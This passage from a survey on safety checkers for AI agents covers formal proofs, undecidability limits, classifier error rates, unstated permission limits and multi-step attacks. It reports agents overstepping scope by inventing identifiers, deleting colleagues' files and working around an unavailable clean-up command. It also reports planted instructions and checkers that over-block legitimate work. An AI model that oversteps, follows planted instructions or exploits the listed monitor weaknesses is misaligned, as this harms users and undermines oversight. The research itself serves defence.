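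Agents without a checker completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks within the policy, and their overall success rates were similar to those of agents with one. The study therefore shows that a checker can't make a weak agent succeed, but it doesn't show that blocking makes an agent worse. The 94.1% is hard to interpret because the paper describes it both as a share of forbidden proposals and as a share of episodes. The checker also let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 episodes, but a checkpoint that lets an action through because earlier ones were rejected is not sound in Ray's sense.

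In the retail tests, most violations by the larger model involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer hesitated to give any details, so an agent working without a checker looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the software accepted it. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. This rule is a safety property because a violation is visible in the call itself, and a gate could enforce it by keeping a list of the identifiers that tools have returned.

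### Proofs that reach from the record to the world

A fixed rule must decide each case by itself, so it has to be simple. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the agent must supply a mathematical proof with every tool call, showing that the call meets the agreed conditions. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof fails. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the conditions can be more complex than those a fixed rule could check.

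In the Airlock example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but no rating is on record, so no valid proof exists and the call fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded answer. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock blocks this without detecting the planted instruction or having any information about the agent's motives.

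For each call, the agent has to prove that every state the tool could lead to satisfies the contract. In simplified form, if s is the recorded state before the call, s′ any state that might follow, D the model of what the tool can do and C the contract's conditions, the statement is

for every s′: D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

The proof, however, is about records and models. Ciliberto and colleagues set out the assumptions needed for it to apply to the real money and passport that the family cares about.

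| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1, sound checking | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| A2, coverage | The model of each tool includes every recorded state it can lead to | The booking tool can record two bookings after a timeout, and the model allows for only one |
| A3, initialisation and control | The contract starts in a state that meets its conditions, and the Airlock's own steps preserve them | The contract starts with €2,100 already committed |
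| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified and uses each accepted proof for one call only | One proof authorises two bookings |
| A5, fidelity | The record remains a true description of the world | The hotel charges a fee that the record omits |
| A6, adequacy | If the record is true and meets the conditions, the world is safe in the intended sense | The budget leaves out a cost that the family meant to include |

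A1 to A4 guarantee that the recorded state meets the contract at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. Nothing in this guarantee rules out hidden fees. Suppose the record shows €1,950 and the hotel adds €120 at the desk. The record is within the budget, but the family has spent €2,070. A5 closes this gap if, for example, the booking tool can fix the maximum charge, fees included, so that the recorded amount is a true upper limit. A6 then takes the last step:

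ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Here ρ(w, s) means that record s truthfully describes world w. If the record is truthful and meets the contract, the world must be safe, but people still have to define "Safe". The hotel clause shows how much can depend on that definition. It relies on a rating from an AI model that both parties accept in advance, so the proof guarantees a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the family will like the hotel.

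A seventh assumption, isolation, amounts to complete mediation by the Airlock. If it holds, people can justify the other assumptions once for a given system and then use any agent with that system. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Theorems cannot show, however, how often a working agent would find the proofs it needs.

### No checker can judge every program

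An agent can also propose to run a program, and then the checker has to judge everything the program might do. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. This is the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, used it to argue that no containment method can be certain to work on an AI far more intelligent than people. The core of the argument is short:

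1. Suppose a checker could always determine, in finite time, whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops on I.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. That would solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.

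For an agent, the new program might be a script that tries one combination of whole numbers after another until it solves some equation, and then deletes the customer database. The script is harmful if and only if the equation has a solution, and no method can determine that for every equation.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the argument. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers only properties of behaviour, a restriction Alfonseca and colleagues leave out when they state it for any property of a program. A checker can easily decide whether a script contains the word "delete", but it cannot decide for every script whether it will ever delete anything. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence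 Alignment*, showing that no procedure can determine for an arbitrary model whether its outputs always satisfy a given non-trivial standard.

These results rule out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker may still be right about the programs a company actually runs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that any attempted solution to the halting problem gives a wrong answer or none in infinitely many cases, but can still succeed in others. Similarly, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues only for arbitrary programs.

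A checker can also test what a script does within a time limit. For example, it can find out whether the script will delete the database within its first hour by running it for an hour in a faithful copy of the system. But a malicious author can make the script wait two hours before deleting the database.

A checkpoint doesn't have to predict what the script will do if it can pause each effect before it happens. Once the search has found its solution, the script has to request the deletion, and the checkpoint can block it then. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a control that decides once, before the program starts, so their proof does not cover this case. Hamlen and colleagues likewise distinguish checking a program before it runs from monitoring it as it runs. A check made beforehand can enforce only properties that an algorithm can decide for every program. For example, no such check can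 determine for every program whether that program will ever overwrite the disk's boot sector, but a monitor can block the attempt.

Watching effects only partly solves the problem. An effect may itself be a program that will run later, such as a hook or a scheduled job. The checkpoint then again has to judge a program in advance, unless that program's effects will also pass through a checkpoint. The monitor also has to recognise the harmful step when it happens, which is easier for a deletion than for a payment to a forger listed in the supplier register.

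### Refusing whatever nobody can prove harmless

A checker need not decide every case. It can allow an action only if it has a proof that the action is harmless, and refuse everything else, including cases in which it runs out of time. The Airlock works this way. The halting argument rules out a checker that allows every harmless action and refuses every harmful one, but it does not rule out a checker that sometimes refuses harmless actions. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can test an arbitrary model for alignment, but that people can build an endless variety of provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. They therefore want the design to guarantee alignment, and they would also require the system always to stop after finitely many steps.

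A checker that never approves a harmful action will also never approve some harmless ones. Suppose a checker never approved a harmful script but eventually approved every harmless one. For any equation, someone could search for a solution while asking the checker about a script that runs the same search and deletes the database if it finds one. Either the search would find a solution, or the checker would approve the script, which would prove that no solution exists. This would determine whether any given equation has a solution, which no general method can do. Better proof methods can let the checker approve more harmless scripts, but never all of them.

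Few companies need to run scripts like that. Most refusals of useful work have more ordinary causes, such as a missing record or a rule that covers too few cases. For example, when Kairos refused every action it could not approve under its written policy, the agent completed half as many tasks.

The safest version of this approach blocks everything. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. When Ray set thresholds for 23 AI models that judge actions, with a strict target for misses and few examples to learn from, all of them blocked everything.

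In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues argued against restricting an advanced AI to programs that people can verify, because problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change are too complex for such programs. Their objection is about usefulness, and they accept that the guarantee is possible. But Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI models can now write the specifications and proofs that once made formal methods so much work, while checking a proof still takes little effort. How much useful work this makes possible depends on the task. An agent that pays invoices needs proofs about a few sums and a list of accounts, whereas for an agent that designs and deploys new software, it may be hard even to state what needs to be proved.

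Even a perfect proof checker needs a correct definition of harm. In the halting argument, the harmful act is a single labelled instruction, but real actions carry no such label. Alfonseca and colleagues also explicitly assume that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies as a program. Translating people's requirements into a formal language is difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of AI models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If the company defines a harmless payment as one that stays under the cap and goes to a registered account, the agent can supply a valid proof that the payment to the forger is harmless.

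The definition must also specify whether failing to act can be harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let someone come to harm "through inaction". Under such a definition, even blocking every action is not safe. If an agent orders supplies for a dialysis clinic, refusing an order can injure a patient, and a checkpoint that can only allow or refuse proposed actions cannot place the order itself.

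## How often model-based checkers err

Ray's theorem on enforceable rules assumes the facts are known, but a rule such as "email no personal data to outsiders" depends on a fact that software can't look up. A filter that searches for phone and account numbers will let through "Marie on the second floor is away until her operation", which reveals a colleague's health. It may also block a nine-digit order number that reveals nothing personal. Enforcing the rule therefore requires judging what the message means.

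Judging whether the user would approve an action is harder still, because the action alone doesn't contain enough information. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent "cancel my job". The agent searches the computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The same command would be right if the user meant that job and wrong if the job belonged to a colleague.

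A judge here is a checker that estimates such facts. Ray's judges rate from 0 to 100 how likely an action is to violate a policy, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Some harmless actions look more like violations than some real violations do, so no threshold separates the two without errors. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless actions.

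### The trade-off curve

Suppose a checker can distinguish only four kinds of email. The percentages here are invented.

| What the checker sees | Share of violating emails | Share of acceptable emails | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer list | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Names and figures in the text | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| An attachment it can't open | 15% | 30% | 0.5 |
| A short note without names | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

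The ratio shows how strongly each kind of evidence points to a violation, so the checker should start by blocking emails with the highest-ratio evidence. If it blocks only emails with customer lists, it misses 50% of violations and blocks 1% of acceptable emails. If it also blocks those with names and figures, it misses 20% and blocks 10%. If it adds those with unopened attachments, it misses 5% and blocks 40%, and it can catch the remaining violations only by blocking every email.

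On a graph with misses along the bottom and false blocks up the side, these points form a curve. It starts at the top left, where the checker blocks everything, drops steeply, and then flattens towards the bottom right, where the checker allows everything. Each further cut in misses adds more false blocks than the one before. Cutting misses from 50% to 20% adds 9 percentage points of false blocks, cutting them from 20% to 5% adds another 30, and removing the last 5% adds another 60.

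No rule that uses the same information can get below this curve. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to gates for agents. For example, a checker that blocks customer lists and unopened attachments misses 35% of violations and blocks 31% of acceptable emails. It would miss fewer violations and block fewer acceptable emails if it blocked names and figures instead of attachments. A similar swap improves any rule that ignores the order of the ratios. Adding more models doesn't help a checker that already makes the best use of its information.

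Giving the checker more information can lower the whole curve. If the checker could open the attachments, it could separate those with personal data from the rest. Caper provides this kind of information by reporting what a command actually did.

However, a real model may use extra information badly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, had nine models judge 227 recorded actions, 143 of which went beyond what the task allowed. They then also gave the models the output of earlier tool calls and details of each target, such as its owner. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. Luna's false-block rate may have fallen, though, since the average across the models fell from 25% to 16%.

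### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used model-based checker. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. The classifier doesn't check searches and edits inside the project, so its error rate excludes harmful edits there, even though auto mode lets them through.

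Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations. Anthropic also withholds tool output, such as the contents of files and web pages, because hostile instructions enter that way. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to some address, the classifier can block the agent from sending them without having read the page, because the user never asked for that. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

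Anthropic also tested versions of the classifier that read different parts of the transcript. The classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it also read the agent's text and the tool output. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

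The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt, and any action it allows runs. If it outputs "block", the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and that second output is final. Because the reasoning stage reviews only blocked actions, it can correct false blocks but can't catch anything the filter missed. It also adds to the misses when it wrongly releases an action that the filter had blocked.

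| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False blocks: 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses: 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 810 of the 850 false blocks but let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, because a tool that wrongly stops one in twelve actions is hard to work with. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate an improvement for people who had turned checks off, but arguably a step back for people who had reviewed every action carefully.

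The 17% is rough. If it stands for nine misses out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% is much less affected by chance, but those calls all came from one company's staff.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. This is the "would the user approve?" problem again, and what the classifier reads often lacks the relevant fact.

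### The same classifier in other tests

Anthropic published these figures when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it has since changed the system. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

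The 7% miss rate comes from attacks that Apollo designed to find weaknesses, and by Anthropic's account they are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic had also seen some of them before it made its changes. The miss rate in ordinary use could be lower, or it could be higher because a well-meant action that goes slightly too far may be harder to recognise than open sabotage. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed artificial leaks much less often than real overeager actions, and in the trial with 1,053 testers it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic gives no new false-block rate, so some of the improvement may come from stricter decisions rather than better ones.

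Results are far worse when the request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 253 actions in tasks designed to leave the user's authorisation unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because file edits skip the classifier. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested a later version on the same kind of task and found that it missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 acceptable ones. Most of the misses involved limits that the user had never stated. The classifier was also inconsistent, missing 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in two further rounds.

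Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do. A company whose staff write short, vague requests should expect a rate above 17%.

### Stronger models

Using a stronger model does not reliably reduce errors. Yang, Zhou and colleagues sent three coding agents' recorded requests to stronger models from the same vendors as the original checkers. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for OpenAI's Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

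In the comparison of nine models, the ten configurations tested missed between 29% and 87% of out-of-scope actions. The configuration that best distinguished these from acceptable actions still missed 29% of them and blocked 30% of the acceptable ones.

Current models do much better on three benchmarks where the judge sees the agent's full history up to the proposed action. *AgentDoG2* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) scores each model by whichever is lower, the share of unsafe actions it catches or the share of safe actions it allows. Averaged over the three benchmarks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 82.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 93.3%. The laboratory's own small model, trained for this task, scored 94.0%. On the hardest benchmark, the three models scored 66.3%, 87.8% and 87.9%, respectively.

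Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of these checkers. On one benchmark, the safety model Qwen3Guard-8B classified 71.2% of actions correctly without catching a single unsafe one, because most of the actions were safe. Even a checker that does well on both safe and unsafe actions can produce mostly false alarms if unsafe actions are rare. On another benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly classified about 85% or more of each kind, but its other scores imply that only about a fifth of the actions it flagged were unsafe.

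### Errors add up over a long run

Dangerous actions are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in any benchmark, but an agent may take thousands of actions. Let q be the share of actions that are dangerous, β the miss rate and H the number of actions. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is

R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 actions to the classifier, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00017)^1000, or about 16%. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions, it also blocks about four of them.

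The next table applies the error rates of both versions of Anthropic's classifier to other runs. Each percentage is the chance that at least one dangerous action runs.

| Share of dangerous actions | Actions | No checker | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.7%, with 85 false blocks | 1.7%, with 4 false blocks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 6%, with 85 false blocks | 16%, with 4 false blocks |
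| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 48%, with 850 false blocks | 82%, with 40 false blocks |

The classifier makes a large difference in a run of 1,000 actions, but after 10,000, a miss is likely with either version. A block is also weak evidence of danger. In the table's 1,000-action run with one expected dangerous action, both stages together block an average of 0.83 dangerous actions and four acceptable ones, so about five of every six blocks are mistakes.

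False blocks make some reports of success hard to interpret. Anthropic writes that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with only 26 checked actions would include a block even if no agent did anything dangerous.

The 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and real actions are not independent. A classifier that treats "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history will probably repeat the mistake later in the session. If the average miss rate stays the same, this clustering means fewer runs contain a miss, but the affected runs contain more misses on average.

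### A guarantee from past examples

A company may want a guarantee instead of an estimate, for example that at most 5% of runs will contain a missed violation. Ray shows how to obtain one with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets the threshold from past examples:

1. Collect n past violations and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose δ, the acceptable share of runs with a missed violation, and divide it by H, the largest number of actions in a run.
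3. Multiply the result by n + 1 and round down to a whole number, k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores, so that the gate blocks anything that scores at least as high.
5. If k is zero, block everything.

With 99 past violations, one action per run and a target miss rate of 5%, k is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next violation resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It gets through only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. This holds even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge will block far more acceptable actions.

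The guarantee assumes that new violations come from the same mix as the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. A new model, tool or kind of task can break this assumption. Manipulated input can also raise the judge's miss rate above the guaranteed level. The 5% is an average over all the sets of examples the company might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate.

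The method blocks everything when it has too few past violations to work from, because k is zero whenever n + 1 is smaller than H/δ. A 5% target for a single action needs at least 19 past violations. Ray had 35 but used only half of them at a time to set the threshold, so all 23 judges blocked everything at that target, however well they could tell violations from acceptable actions. The same target needs 1,999 violations for a run of 100 actions and 19,999 for a run of 1,000. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions would support a 5% guarantee only for runs of one or two actions.

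The requirement grows so quickly because the method allows for every action in the run being a violation. Ray also describes a version that uses whole recorded runs as examples and doesn't divide by H. This version needs far fewer examples, but the recorded runs must resemble future runs as a whole.

Even with enough examples, guaranteeing a low miss rate can mean blocking many acceptable actions. If even a few violations score as low as harmless actions, the threshold has to drop to catch them, which also blocks harmless actions. With a target of missing at most 10% of violations, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed 1.0% in Ray's test but blocked 78% of acceptable requests. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, and the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%.

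### What the agent does after a block

Most of these tests score a judge on recorded actions, but in a live run, blocking an action changes what the agent does next. After a blocked payment, one agent may correct the account number, while another may try to send the money through a different tool.

Ray proves that offline scores can't determine how well a gate will work in such cases. Two agents might behave identically until an action is blocked, after which one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The judge's scores and the recordings made without a gate are the same for both agents, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. But the gate has to do more to keep the second agent safe, and it will block more acceptable actions as a result.

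Ray also ran an agent, the small model Qwen2.5 7B, with and without gates. It worked through 949 simulated cases in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, each with malicious instructions planted in the material it read.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 of 949 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |
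| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3B gate prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking 78% of calls. A gate that blocked the same share at random would leave about ten successful attacks, if each attack needed a single call and the agent never tried again. In the 560 office cases, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the 3B gate still blocked 85% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate was much less disruptive, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. On Ray's separate set of hand-labelled actions, the 7B judge had recognised violations better than the 3B judge, so its offline score would have been a poor guide to which gate stopped more attacks.

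When Ray repeated 389 of the cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the number of attacks that succeeded without a gate also changed between runs of the same cases, from 45 in the original to 38 in the repeat.

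*Think Before You Act* (2026) offers better evidence that the interruption itself can matter. Its gate, JevAct, returns a suspicious call to the agent with feedback and lets the agent revise it. On simulated airline tasks, the researchers compared the gate with a simple request to reconsider every change to the database. Reconsidering barely helped GPT-4.1, raising the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts from 26% to 28%, while the full gate raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, reconsidering, flagging calls at random and the full gate each raised the share from 32% to 42%, so the gate's verdicts added no measurable benefit beyond the chance to reconsider.

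Judges that agree on nearly all recorded decisions can still lead to very different results in live runs. JevAct uses a judge to decide whether an agent may give up on a customer's problem. A smaller and a larger version of this judge agreed on 97.0% of 609 recorded decisions, but in live telecom tests, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 97.4% of tasks in all three attempts with the smaller judge and only 80.7% with the larger one.

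Repeated attempts also increase the chance that a dangerous action gets through. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row. If an agent kept proposing dangerous variants and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, one would get through before auto mode stopped the agent in 43% of cases. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to classify similar actions the same way and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

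A checker can also use what it has already blocked to judge later proposals. In a two-step example that Ray constructed, the agent's second proposal gets the same low risk score every time, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the checker blocked a suspicious first proposal and only 2% of the time if it blocked an innocent-looking one. To keep unsafe runs to 5%, a checker with a single fixed threshold has to block an average of 1.14 acceptable proposals per run. A checker that takes its earlier blocks into account has to block only 0.55. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row is a crude version of this.

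## Why an action can be inspected, permitted and still unsafe

A checker can read an action correctly, apply every rule it has and still fail to prevent harm. This can happen when the action crosses a limit the user never stated, when harm builds up over several steps that are each acceptable alone, or when the harm depends on a fact or purpose that isn't in anything the checker can read.

### Rules nobody stated

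A user asks a coding agent to delete the old experiment files for a range of tickets. The user means their own files but doesn't say so. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves the deletion. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence limiting the request to the user's own files, the checker blocked the same deletion.

The example comes from their study of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The misses occurred on tasks from AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and clean up files and branches. Its creators, Ji, Li and colleagues, deliberately left the limits of the requests vague. An answer key lists what the agent may change in each task, and any other change is out of scope. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. The checkers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and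 93% in Codex. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the acceptable ones, so a block did not indicate that an action was out of scope.

For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. These rules limited the task to one owner's objects, one environment or one piece of software. Stronger checking models did not reliably miss fewer wrong actions because they read the same request, without the rule. A stronger model can block actions more readily, but then it also blocks deletions the user wanted.

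Adding more context fails for a different reason. Tool output can show that a file belongs to a colleague, but this matters only if the user wanted colleagues' files left alone. The next table gives average miss rates for nine models, in ten configurations, that judged the same recorded actions.

| What the checker received | Misses, original request | Misses, rule added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request and the tool calls | 58% | 9% |
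| The same, with tool output | 62% | 2% |
| The same, with tool output and current details of the target | 59% | 1% |

Tool output helped the checker only when the checker also had the rule. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker can't apply the rule "only Alex's jobs" without information about who owns the job. For job cancellations, the miss rate was 60% with the rule alone and 4% with the rule and the tool output. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read tool output, so it can't look up the owner.

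The products' own checkers also improved. Adding the rules cut their misses on the recorded actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. (Yang, Zhou and colleagues give these ranges both for the 132 actions and for all 143.) False blocks fell as well, from 42% to 2% in Claude Code. The rules therefore helped the checkers tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, since merely becoming stricter would have made them block more acceptable actions.

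Putting the rules in the request affected the agents most. All three repeated the 128 tasks with the rules included, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in the 384 reruns. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. These agents had been overstepping because they didn't know the limits. An agent under an attacker's influence might ignore a written limit, so the company would still need the checkpoint.

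The researchers took the added rules from the answer key that defined which actions were correct. The 8% to 26% therefore measures how well a checker applies a complete and accurate rule, not how much a company would gain from rules that busy employees write. Yang, Zhou and colleagues report that in another study, which clarified only which environment the user meant, agents still changed the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

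### Danger and consent are separate questions

Some checkers approved actions even after identifying them as unauthorised by the user. Codex's checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one test with the rules added, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

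Anthropic's classifier tends to detect the danger but accept weak evidence of consent, such as "Clean up the PR", whereas the other checker let low risk make up for missing consent. Anthropic's classifier also sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as covering a similar action later. Yang, Zhou and colleagues recommend that designers specify how the judgements of risk and consent combine. A simple rule would block any unauthorised action, however harmless it looks, though this would help only where the limits of authorisation are clear.

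Some misses on AmPermBench are not problems of consent. Of the actions that Ji, Li and colleagues recorded in Claude Code, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, which had the same effect. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did judge and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so sending it every edit would have left most of the problem in place.

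### Who would write the missing rules

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that agents given an unclear request guess more often than they ask the user. They took 69 routine operations tasks, each based on a real incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. They worded each task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, and tested five combinations of agent and model. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

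Vagueness about the target caused most wrong-target errors. The agents were barely less willing to act when the wording placed the same operation on a shared or production system. The researchers count the PocketOS deletion as a case of this kind, because nothing confined the agent to the test environment.

Users could also set standing rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to approve each action, one relied on automatic review by a model, and one wrote rules beforehand. Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and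 reading private information.

The group with its own rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group with individual approval and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. This isn't surprising, since a rule about "deleting" doesn't separate a person's own files from their colleagues', and few people want to allow or forbid every deletion. The study is therefore stronger evidence against broad categories than against written rules in general, but it also suggests that people won't readily produce the precise limits that worked so well in Yang, Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

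Rules also go out of date. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent processes a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. Its written procedure doesn't call for a review by the purchasing department below $50,000, but current company policy requires one above $25,000. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount matches the purchase order, so the agent proceeds. The supplier's record is flagged for a purchasing review and the order's purchasing approval is still pending, but the agent doesn't act on either because the procedure doesn't tell it to check them.

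### Harm that builds up over several steps

An up-to-date rule can still fail to prevent harm if it applies only to single actions and the harm comes from a combination. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, generated 483 test cases in which someone with access to the agent makes a series of requests that lead to two to six tool calls. Every call except the last is harmless alone, and the last does damage only because of the earlier ones. For example, an ordinary clean-up might remove the only remaining copy of a document. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against eight agents.

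That figure measures how readily agents go along with such a series, not how often a checkpoint would miss one. The only defences in the study were instructions to the agent. The instruction that worked best on the first attempt told the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call. It lowered the attack success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points, but the gain shrank when the attacker adapted. The attacker had full knowledge of the tools and data and could invent the earlier conversation. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now old.

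A checkpoint that keeps a record of the whole run can apply rules about sequences. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five such rules in a formal logic of time. The rule for deletions reads, in simplified form:

for every action a: destructive(a) ⇒ someone approved a earlier

The other four apply the same requirement to payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and changing settings or devices. The researchers used recorded runs, not live agents, and checked them with MonPoly, an existing program that tests event logs against rules of this type. It flagged the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 STAC cases (71.8%). Three other programs, one with a mathematically verified core, flagged the same 347, so a bug in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the result.

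The rules also raised many false alarms. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office applications, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks by planted text but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, so a bank that blocked every flagged run would stop about four out of five legitimate tasks. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should look at, but not for blocking runs.

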